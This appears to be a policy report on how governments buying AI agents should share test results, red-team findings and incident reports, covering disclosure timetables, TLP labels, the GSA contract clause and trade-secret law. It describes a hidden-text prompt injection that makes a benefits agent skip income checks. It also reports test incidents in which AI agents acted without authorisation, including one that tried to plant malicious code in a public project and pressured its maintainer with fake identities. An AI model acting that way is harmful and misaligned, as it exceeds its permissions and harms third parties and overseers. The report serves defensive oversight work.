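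This reason for withholding evidence applies more strongly to unreleased models than to procured agents. A product already sold in several countries is no longer secret, and a foreign competitor can often buy it and study it. Test results for such products belong in what Thurnherr calls the "gray area", where institutes should weigh the benefits and risks of sharing. Agencies could start by sharing test results for released products, leaving out the vendor's source code and plans.

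Sharing can also help companies. Thurnherr argues that common evaluation methods would save them from meeting different demands in each country. A vendor that sells the benefits agent to ten governments would probably prefer one common security test to ten slightly different ones.

A government could still bias the shared results by submitting every good result for its national champion and leaving out the bad ones. A pool should therefore require members to register each test before they run it and report the outcome either way. Another member should repeat a random sample of the tests. If each repeat costs $20,000, ten a year would cost $200,000, which ten governments could easily afford between them.

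### Different laws

An action that counts as a failure in one country may be lawful in another. During the third joint exercise, the markers disagreed about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Similarly, one country's law may require a benefits office to share a claimant's medical details with an assessor, while another's may require the claimant's consent first.

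This is a good reason not to accept another country's verdict, but governments can still share what the agent did. Singapore and Korea put the data-handling rules into the tasks and checked specific facts. Agency B could report that its agent sent a medical note to an outside assessor in 12 of 200 runs, and attach the agent's instructions. The ministry abroad could then decide whether its own law allows this and, if not, change the instructions and run the test again.

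## Who should receive red-team findings and incident reports, and when?

An agency that finds a weakness in an AI agent should tell the vendor at once. It should warn other buyers the same day, leaving out the wording of the attack, and publish an account once those buyers have a fix. It can share incident reports more widely and without waiting for a fix, after removing details that identify claimants or staff. Software security and aviation have had rules like these for decades, but few of the new reporting schemes for AI cover the agents that governments buy.

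A red-team finding, unlike a test score, can help an attacker until the vendor fixes the flaw, so it matters a lot when the finding is shared. Delaying an incident report does much less to protect people, because a claimant's medical details will be just as private next year. It helps more to remove personal details before sharing the report. Agency B's report that an empty database field led to 212 wrong letters is just as useful to other buyers without the claimants' names.

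### How researchers disclose software flaws

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The two agree on a publication date, the maker writes a fix, and they publish it with a description of the flaw. A coordinator can step in if the flaw affects several companies or the maker doesn't reply. One coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days.

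In July 2026, US, British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies jointly advised software makers on how to receive reports of flaws and fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

Findings can leak before the agreed date. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, planned to release fixes for two critical flaws on 22 October 2026. On 20 October an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool spread online, and a security company confirmed the flaws. The maintainers released the fixes a day early (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, and they left out the setting that would have protected people until the fixes came out. An agency should therefore write its public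 warning on the first day, in case of a leak.

The secrecy had not fully protected PHP's users even before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, so a buyer that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before its release.

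Secrecy without a deadline also has drawbacks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years. They may not have realised how dangerous it was, but a 90-day deadline would have expired about 21 months before the crisis.

AI agents complicate these rules because a weakness may have no complete fix. Adding a filter or retraining the model may only cut an attack's success rate, for example from 7 in 50 to 1 in 50. Buyers need both figures, and someone other than the vendor should measure the rate after the change.

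But buyers of an agent can do more to protect themselves. The same afternoon, without waiting for the vendor, Agency B can withdraw the agent's permission to update records, which stops the hidden-text attack from altering them.

### Should other buyers hear before the fix?

Suppose nine other agencies let the benefits agent alter records, the vendor needs two months to fix the flaw, and there is a 10% chance that a fraudster independently discovers the attack in that time. If Agency B tells only the vendor, an average of 0.9 other agencies (10% of nine) will be exposed to a fraudster who knows the attack.

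If Agency B warns all nine, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the attack, the chance that a fraudster learns of it rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁹, or about 18%. But if eight agencies withdraw the permission, only one remains open to the attack, and the average falls to 0.18. If only three agencies act, six remain open and the average is 1.07, which is worse than if Agency B had not warned them.

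With these numbers, the warning does more good than harm if at least four of the nine act on it. Agency B should therefore warn only the agencies that use the product, since the others could leak the warning but have nothing to switch off. It should tell the agencies it warns what to switch off and ask them to confirm they have done so. Leaving out the exact wording also makes a leak less useful to a fraudster.

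Small public bodies may need help to act on a warning. Many US local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The vendor could apply the temporary restriction for them if the contract allows it.

### Labels that limit onward sharing

Security teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses a label, and recipients must ask the sender before sharing the message more widely than the label allows.

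| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If an agency reports an attack to a vendor under TLP:AMBER, the vendor could send the wording of the attack to its clients, who include every other buyer. TLP:AMBER+STRICT prevents this, but it also stops the vendor from telling the company that developed the model. The agency would have to write to the developer directly or give the vendor permission to share the report with it.

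A label such as TLP:RED has no legal force of its own, so a city must still release a document if its public records law requires it. Agency B should check that law first. If the law has no exemption for security, Agency B should send the city only what it would be willing to see in a newspaper.

### Sharing centres and the risk of a central store

In the US, many industries share security warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Members report threats they have seen, and the centre warns the other members. Water, finance, health care, and state and local governments all have centres. In July 2026, the water centre issued a bulletin marked TLP:CLEAR about Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026).

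Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws that AI has found, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get the flaws fixed. Its reports go into a database at Carnegie Mellon. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris calls such a collection of unfixed flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". She also warns that the coordinators don't have enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

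Attackers target government systems for sharing information. According to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026), hackers reportedly broke into servers of the Homeland Security Information Network in late May and early June 2026. Federal, state and local officials use the network to share intelligence and coordinate emergency responses. The hackers may have obtained sensitive but unclassified information, though as of early July it was unclear how much. The network had also exposed personal information before. The case is good evidence that a sharing network can be breached, but it doesn't show whether agencies would have kept the same information safer on their own.

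Suppose ten agencies each hold four unfixed findings and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a year. On average, attackers would get two findings a year. If one central store held all 40 findings and had the same chance of a breach, the average would still be two, but a single breach would expose all 40. Attackers would try harder to break into the central store, although its owner could afford better protection than a small agency could.

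Agencies can avoid most of the risk of theft by putting only an index in the central store. Each entry would name the product, the affected versions, the possible harm and a contact at the agency that found the flaw. That agency and the national testing body would keep the attack's wording. A thief who copied the index would still learn which products to target, but would have to rediscover each attack.

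### Why people report mistakes

Agencies also need to hear about accidental failures, and aviation has had the most practice with these. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

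The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. They also send alerts about hazards to people who can fix them.

People who report get limited protection. If they broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, provided they have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

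Evidence that rules like these work comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents but kept the reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law introduced the duty and the protections together, so these figures can't show which had more effect, but they do show that a low count can mean staff are not reporting incidents. Whoever runs a pool of AI incident reports should therefore never rank agencies by the number they submit.

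GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* suggests that companies may hesitate to tell the government about unfixed flaws because it is unclear what protection they would get. A 2015 US law protects companies from some liability when they share cyber threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says it was again close to expiry in mid-November. Agencies and vendors would be unwise to base a long-term arrangement on the law alone.

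For the benefits agent, the national testing body could take NASA's role. A clerk who approved a bad letter, or an engineer who set a permission wrongly, could report it there in confidence. Honest mistakes would not lead to discipline, but snooping in claimants' files still would. The protection should cover staff, but not release the agency from its obligations to the public. Agency B should tell the 212 claimants who got wrong letters on 19 October before any other agency is told, and the claimants should keep any right to compensation.

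Agency A should hear the same day, because its agent uses the same database connection and could fail the next morning. A short alert about the empty field would be enough, and the full report could follow once staff know the cause.

### What the new AI reporting rules cover

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, for describing the incident, the harm and the system involved. An agency could use these fields in its own reports and add others for the agent's tools and permissions. The framework sets a format for reports but doesn't require agencies to file them.

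The EU's AI Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national regulator within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody has died. The Act would treat the benefits agent as high-risk because a public authority uses it to assess benefit claims. A benefits office that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It is doubtful whether 212 unnecessary demands for documents would count.

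Under the Act as passed, this duty was to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. A benefits office may therefore get little from these reports before then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. In both cases the reports go to regulators, and the Act gives other buyers no right to see them.

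In July 2025 the White House proposed a US centre for sharing information about AI, the AI-ISAC. Companies and agencies would use it to exchange threat intelligence, details of flaws and incident reports about AI systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the plan as a draft memo and had no launch date. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first US centre to serve a technology rather than a sector. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the current centres could do the job.

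In November 2026 the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, which has contacts with many of these organisations, had been missing from public discussion of the task force.

| Scheme | Would it cover the benefits agent? | Would other buyers hear? |
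|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Yes, for flaws in the vendor's software; a weakness that depends on one agency's settings may not qualify | Yes, on publication |
| Gold Eagle | Possibly, for software flaws; it does not replace incident reporting | Yes, if it passes on a warning or fix |
| AI-ISAC | Probably, for security threats and incidents; not running as of February 2026 | Members probably would |
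| OECD framework | Yes, if the agency chooses to use the format | Only if the agency shares the report |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for serious incidents, once the high-risk rules apply | Not automatically |
| GSA's contract clause | Yes, if the clause is in the contract; vendors must give some notices within 72 hours | Not automatically |

The US schemes mostly cover security. Agency A would not reliably learn about the empty database field from any of the schemes in the table, although that failure is easy to describe and could happen to any customer. Governments that want other buyers to receive such reports will have to require this in their own purchasing rules.

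### What the UK institute disclosed in 2026

A good incident report can be useful even to buyers of other products. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skill. It stopped the test within about an hour. A week later, it published its *Incident Report* (2026) and a longer technical report.

The institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

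Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, or 21% of the 43 runs with that model. A buyer shouldn't treat 21% as the chance that the model misbehaves at work, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

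The institute informed people in a sensible order. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties. It then published what it knew and what it was still unsure of, and added the explanation later.

On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident in depth. On 23 October, the UK AI Security Institute published a follow-up analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project.

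A benefits office could not have bought this configuration. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains. But the office could still learn how to set up and test its own agent:

- It should block internet access that the agent doesn't need. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't review the decision quickly enough as models improved.
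- It should include some tasks that the agent can't complete with its permitted tools, and check that it stops and asks for help. In some of the institute's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it had to go beyond the intended task.
- It should watch what the agent does while it runs. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the first unauthorised action.

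The institute also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Agencies should search their own logs too when a colleague reports a new kind of failure, since the agent may have been failing that way for months.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, because an outside company's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. This arrangement would suit a serious incident involving an agent bought by a government, because one independent investigator could see everything, and other buyers could read its conclusions without seeing claimants' files or the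 vendor's secrets.

### The route for Agency B's finding

Agency B discovered the hidden-text attack on 3 September and told the vendor on 4 September, which is day 0.

That day, Agency B sends the full record, including the letter, to the vendor and the national testing body. It also sends a copy to the model's developer, because the same text may work on other products. The testing body repeats the attack to check whether Agency B simply misconfigured its agent. It doesn't delay the warning while it does this, because a false alarm would only mean a few days of extra checks for other buyers.

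The testing body then sends a short warning to every agency that uses the product, and to its counterpart in the ministry's country:

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT, 4 September. Hidden text in a scanned letter can make the benefits agent skip the income check, even if the agent has read-only access. If your agent can update records, it may also mark the check as complete. Until there is a fix, switch off updates to the income-check field and have a caseworker confirm income on every claim with a scanned letter. Please reply by 8 September to say what you have done.

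Agency A and the ministry abroad need the sentence about read-only access, because the attack can still spoil their agents' drafts.

Suppose the vendor releases a fix on 6 October, day 32. The testing body tries the attack 200 times with varied wording, and it never works. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate is probably below 1.5%. On 8 October the testing body tells buyers that they can restore the permission after installing the fix and running a short test of their own. It publishes an account on 3 November, day 60, after buyers have had four weeks to install the fix and test it. If the vendor had produced no fix, the testing body would have published the warning on day 90 so that claimants and legislators knew about the risk.

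| Field | Vendor, developer and testing body, day 0 | Other buyers, day 0 | Other buyers, after the fix | Public, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | TLP:GREEN | TLP:CLEAR |
| Product and versions | Full configuration | Product and affected versions | Affected and fixed versions | Affected and fixed versions |
| What can go wrong | Full description with logs | Skipped check; false entry in the database | Same, with the conditions that make it likelier | Same, in plain language |
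| How the attack works | Exact text and scanned letter | Hidden text in a scanned letter | General method and an artificial example | Hidden text in a scanned letter |
| Success rate | 7 of 50 with updates allowed; 6 of 50 drafts when read-only | Left out | Rates before and after the fix | Rates before and after the fix |
| What to do | Request for a fix and a date | Temporary restrictions | Install, retest, restore the permission | Whom to contact about a wrong decision |
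| Who found it | Agency B and a named contact | The testing body's contact | Agency B, if it agrees | Agency B, if it agrees |
| Claimants' details | None; the test letter is fictional | None | None | Number of real claims affected, if any |

The exact text of a successful attack never becomes public. The testing body adds it to the secret part of the common suite, along with several variations, and tries them all on every new release. If one works again after an update, the testing body sends buyers a new warning that day.

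## Which confidentiality objections from vendors hold up?

Vendors have a good case for keeping their internal documents private, and for keeping the details of a flaw secret until there is a fix. Their objection to sharing results from an agency's own tests of an agent it bought is weak, because US and EU confidentiality rules mainly protect what companies hand over. But an agency can still be unable to share those results if nobody considered sharing when writing the contract.

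According to GAO's 2026 audit, FEMA could not share an AI model's outputs with its partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it awarded the contract. A vendor that has won the contract has little reason to give away extra rights, so an agency that asks late can expect to pay for them or go without. Agencies could have the same problem sharing test evidence. A log from a test of the benefits agent contains the letters that the agent drafted, and an agency with no rights in those letters might be able to share only the score.

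### The GSA clause, from March to October

GSA has tried to settle many of these questions in a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and a second in March, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). Companies objected strongly. GSA published a revision in June, took comments until 3 August, and released the final text in memo RGO-2026-01. Contracting officers have had to use the clause for new AI purchases since 19 October. The terms may change again because GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets the agency apply a rule before it finishes formal rulemaking.

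The table compares the three main versions of the GSA clause. The June column draws on two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The last column draws on Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that goes through the clause paragraph by paragraph.

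| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests by the government | At any time, with its own benchmarks; vendor must provide the tools | Kept | Kept, but the vendor need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Ownership of benchmarks | The government owns them and need not reveal them | It must reveal them only if it cites biased AI as grounds for acting against the vendor | Unclear |
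| Vendor's documents | On request and in confidence | Same, but no duty to hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets | Still due on request; confidentiality terms unclear |
| Notice within 72 hours | Security incidents | Security incidents and any known breach of the clause | Material violations of the clause; security incidents unclear |
| Notice within seven days | Changes that make the AI materially more biased, less safe or less accurate | Kept, with more flexibility in emergencies | Kept |

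The final text keeps the government's right to test almost intact. The government can assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, on the system as its own staff use it. The final text also strengthens its remedy by letting it suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

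The "unclear" entries matter for pooling. In March, GSA promised that the government would not disclose vendors' confidential documents "absent specific legal requirements", and it classed benchmarks, test data and methods as government data. Neither Will nor Zava mentions these terms when describing the final version, so an official who wants to rely on either term should check the memo first.

Vendors must describe each harmful change, its purpose, how they evaluated it and what negative effects they found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the agent has started making mistakes. Every agency whose contract includes the clause should get its own notice. Sharing would mainly help buyers without the clause, such as a city, a foreign ministry or a federal agency on an older contract.

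The clause also requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. Ten agencies that buy the same agent could use that time to run one shared test of the new model. But if another company controls the old model's retirement date, the vendor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access.

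### Can an agency pass its results on?

The March draft has no term expressly allowing an agency to share test results with another agency, a state or a foreign government, and no term forbidding it. It names only the vendor and other companies that supply the AI as recipients, so that they can fix problems. What follows is inference from the wording, and a court could disagree.

Under that draft, the government owns the AI's outputs and the benchmarks, and an owner can normally show its property to whomever it likes. GSA also defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, which includes federal agencies and, for information technology, state and local governments. Logs that one agency gave to another would therefore arguably stay within "the Government", as might logs given to a city that buys through GSA. A foreign ministry would ordinarily fall outside the definition.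 However, GSA probably wrote that definition to settle who can place orders, and a vendor could argue that each contract gives rights only to the agency that signed it.

The safest reading of the final text is that a federal agency may share its own measurements with another federal agency, since OMB has told agencies to share what they learn and no known term prevents it. The argument for sharing with states is weaker, since their officials work under different secrecy rules, and it is weakest for foreign governments. An agency that wants to share with either should get a contract term that allows it.

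The government also has secrets to protect. The final clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works or its nonpublic priorities. The definition is meant to restrict vendors, but it also fits many test logs. A full log from the benefits agent might show a fraudster which claims caseworkers never check. The agency should remove such details before sharing the log, even if the vendor has no objection.

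### Supplied by the vendor or measured by the agency

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and many kinds of confidential business information without legal authority. Officials who do so can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act covers what officials learn by examining a company as well as what the company sends them, so the log of a test they run themselves may still contain information they can't share. Officials face much less legal risk if the vendor has agreed to the disclosure in the contract.

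The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", but a federal agency does not count as a person. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to withhold details of emergency loans, because the Fed's own decisions to lend were not information obtained from the borrowers. By the same reasoning, an error rate that an agency calculated from its own test should fall outside the exemption, unless it repeats figures the vendor supplied.

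Vendors have strong protection for the information they do supply. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. Lower courts ordered the release because they were not convinced it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed and dropped the harm test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, and courts have disagreed about what this requirement adds.

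The strength of a vendor's claim to secrecy therefore depends on who runs the test. OMB allows an agency to leave testing to the vendor. If the vendor then gives the agency a score in confidence, the score counts under FOIA as information "obtained from a person", and the public may never see it. If the agency runs the same test and gets the same score, the vendor has little claim to secrecy, though the government might still withhold the result for its own reasons, such as protecting internal deliberations. FOIA governs release to the public, so an agency can still share an exempt result with another federal agency.

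EU procurement law makes a similar distinction. Article 21 of the 2014 procurement directive forbids public buyers from disclosing information that companies "forwarded" to them and marked as confidential, unless national law provides otherwise. In *Antea Polska* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that buyers must check whether information deserves protection, even if the bidder has labelled it confidential. No company forwards a score that the buyer measures itself, so the article probably doesn't cover it. The EU's trade secrets directive also allows a buyer to learn about a product by testing it, if the buyer lawfully possesses the product and no valid duty restricts this. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers may not be in the buyer's possession, so the contract should state that the buyer may test it.

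The UK's Procurement Act 2023 depends less on where information came from. A public body can withhold "sensitive commercial information", which includes anything likely to prejudice somebody's commercial interests, if there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. A bad test score could count as sensitive even if the buyer measured it, but an overriding public interest in withholding it is hard to show when other public bodies are about to buy the same product. The Act also requires buyers to set performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million and to publish an assessment against them at least once a year. A benefits office could make accuracy on the common suite one of those indicators.

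The table applies these rules to the benefits agent.

| Record | Origin | What the agency could share with other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's internal test methods | Supplied | Nothing, unless the vendor agrees or a law requires it |
| The vendor's notice of a harmful change | Supplied | Affected versions and likely effects, if the contract allows it |
| Score from a test that the vendor ran | Supplied | Whatever the contract allows |
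| Score from a test that the agency ran | Measured | The score and the configuration |
| Test log that reveals the vendor's hidden instructions | Both | The log with the instructions removed |
| Incident report by the agency's staff | Measured | The report without personal details |

### Trade secrets

The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade group of companies that sell to the US government, has made the fullest case on trade secrets. It filed two sets of comments on the clause under slightly different names. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed in August as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, it objected to a duty to document a model's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters" and the vendor's methods of testing for bias. It pointed out that a vendor often licenses the model from a developer that won't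 reveal such things. It also feared that data-export rules could force vendors to disclose their software's internal design.

These are fair objections to handing over documents, but they hardly apply to a pool of test results. To use Agency A's results, Agency B needs the scores, the release numbers, the permissions and a description of what went wrong, but not an explanation of how the model reaches its answers. The June draft already exempted vendors from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets, and a pool would lose almost nothing under the same exemption.

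The objection is stronger when a test reveals a vendor's secret. Suppose Agency B's testers persuade the agent to print the instructions that the vendor wrote for it. The instructions may still be the vendor's trade secret, even though the testers obtained them on their own. Agency B can report that the agent revealed its instructions in 4 of 50 attempts and send the text only to the vendor.

Vendors and governments could also dispute who owns the logs. The Coalition asked GSA to confirm that vendors keep telemetry, security logs and usage metrics that contain no government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from data outputs. A processing time clearly belongs in that category, but a record that the agent opened a claimant's file at 09:14 may not. Another buyer needs such records to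 understand a failure, so the contract should list logs of tool calls as government data.

### Licences that forbid publishing benchmarks

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent. People in the industry call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose benchmarks in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmark results, and other database companies did the same.

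*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found substantial variation. An agency therefore has to read the terms for each model behind its agent, which may include terms it never signed.

Courts don't always enforce bans on publishing product reviews. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a term requiring customers to get its consent first. But the state's attorney general had argued that the wording deceived consumers, and a government department that negotiated its contract with lawyers present could hardly make that argument.

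GSA is in a stronger position because its clause takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. The clause probably overrides a ban on running tests. It may not override a ban on publishing the results, because a vendor could argue that a right to run a test doesn't conflict with a duty to keep the result private. Giving a score to nine other agencies in confidence is not publication in the ordinary sense, but some licences may forbid disclosure to any third party. An express right to share results would settle both points.

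The Coalition is right that the clause binds the vendor, whose own agreement with the model's developer may contain terms the vendor can't renegotiate. It suggested that GSA negotiate government terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that have accepted. A right to share test results would fit well in those terms. GSA would have to negotiate it only once per developer, and small vendors would not face conflicting obligations under two contracts.

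### Security

The Coalition's filings are mostly about property and cost, but a vendor could also object that test results show criminals where to attack. An attack's exact wording does show them this, but routine scores do not. A vendor that accepts the previous section's timetable for disclosing flaws has little left to object to on security grounds.

Vendors have better reason to worry about recipients outside the federal government. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal officials, so a state employee or foreign official who leaked a vendor's document would not break it, though other laws might apply. These recipients should agree in writing to the same limits before they get anything the vendor supplied. A city whose public records law would override that agreement should not get the vendor's documents.

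### Unfair comparisons

The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, which responded to the March draft, objected to "black box" evaluation, in which the government could penalise a vendor using criteria the vendor had never seen. In August the Coalition added that a vendor could carry out every instruction correctly and still be blamed for the behaviour of a model it didn't build.

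Singapore and South Korea got very different safety scores from the same test of the same model, which supports vendors' concern that a score can mislead without its configuration. A vendor would have good reason to complain if an agency circulated only the lower score. The remedy is to send the configuration with the score. If governments kept the results secret, buyers would have to rely on vendors' marketing figures, which are no easier to compare.

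Vendors should also be able to reply. US federal agencies have long shared written evaluations of contractors' past work through a common database, where contractors can add comments. With the same right, a vendor could point out that an agency had used an outdated release or switched off a safeguard. Other buyers could then judge for themselves, and some mistakes would be found before anyone relied on the score.

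A vendor that disputes a score will want to see the tasks its agent failed, which conflicts with keeping them secret. For most disputes, the category scores and similar practice tasks described earlier should be enough. If the government is about to end a contract because of the result, the vendor should see the actual tasks. GSA accepted a similar principle in June, when it agreed to explain the basis for a finding of bias before holding a vendor liable. The testing body would have to retire any tasks it showed the vendor. At the $500 per claim assumed earlier, showing 20 failed claims would cost $10,000, a small amount to spend on deciding a large contract fairly.

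### Help for rivals

A competitor could learn from detailed results which kinds of claim a product handles badly, and mention them in its next sales pitch. US procurement law bars officials from revealing bids or the government's evaluation of them before a contract award, and the EU procurement directive lets buyers withhold details that might harm fair competition. Agencies should therefore hold back results from a live tender until the award.

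The remaining risk depends mostly on who reads the results. Agencies that buy the product don't compete with the vendor, but the consultants who help them test it might also work for a competitor. The pool could bar such consultants from seeing vendors' documents and detailed logs. It shouldn't hide a product's weaknesses from buyers merely because a rival might gain from them, since a buyer has good reason to reject an agent that sends wrongful refusals.

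Less obviously, pooling can be unfair to products that have been tested more. After ten agencies have tested the benefits agent, the pool might hold a dozen findings against it and none against a new competitor that nobody has tested. A hurried official could easily choose the competitor. Vendors with many government customers would then have a reason to resist pooling even if their products were better than average. Buyers can prevent this by giving every bidder the same test and the same practice tasks. The pool should also show how much testing each product has had next to its number of findings.

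### Would vendors disclose less?

The Coalition warned in March, and again in August, that GSA's terms would have a "chilling effect" on companies' use of AI and would drive some of them out of the government market. Palantir called for GSA to withdraw the rule. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that, after the final text came out, the Alliance for Digital Innovation said several terms could still hamper technology companies that want to sell to government.

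It is too early to know whether they were right, since the final clause has been mandatory for less than two months. GSA has also dropped some of the terms that most alarmed companies in March, including a ban on all foreign AI components and a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft, though it still wanted GSA to narrow the government's claims to data and intellectual property. None of these objections was specifically about agencies sharing test results with one another, so they are weak evidence of how vendors would react to such sharing.

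A narrower version of the worry is more convincing. An engineer who knows that 50 public bodies will read a notice may write a vaguer one. A vendor might also look less carefully for problems, because its seven-day duty starts only when it identifies a harmful change. The Coalition itself noted that, without continuous testing, a vendor might miss an increase in bias caused by an update. A vendor that tests rarely would therefore have fewer problems to report than a careful one.

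Governments can reduce this temptation by treating required and voluntary information differently. The contract should let agencies share the notices it requires, since all buyers of the affected version need them. If an engineer volunteers an explanation of why an attack worked, the agency should keep it confidential unless the vendor agrees to release it. The monthly reruns proposed earlier would also catch some harmful changes that the vendor had missed or understated. If accuracy falls in a rerun and no notice has arrived, the agency can ask the vendor what it tested.

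### Contract terms that would allow sharing

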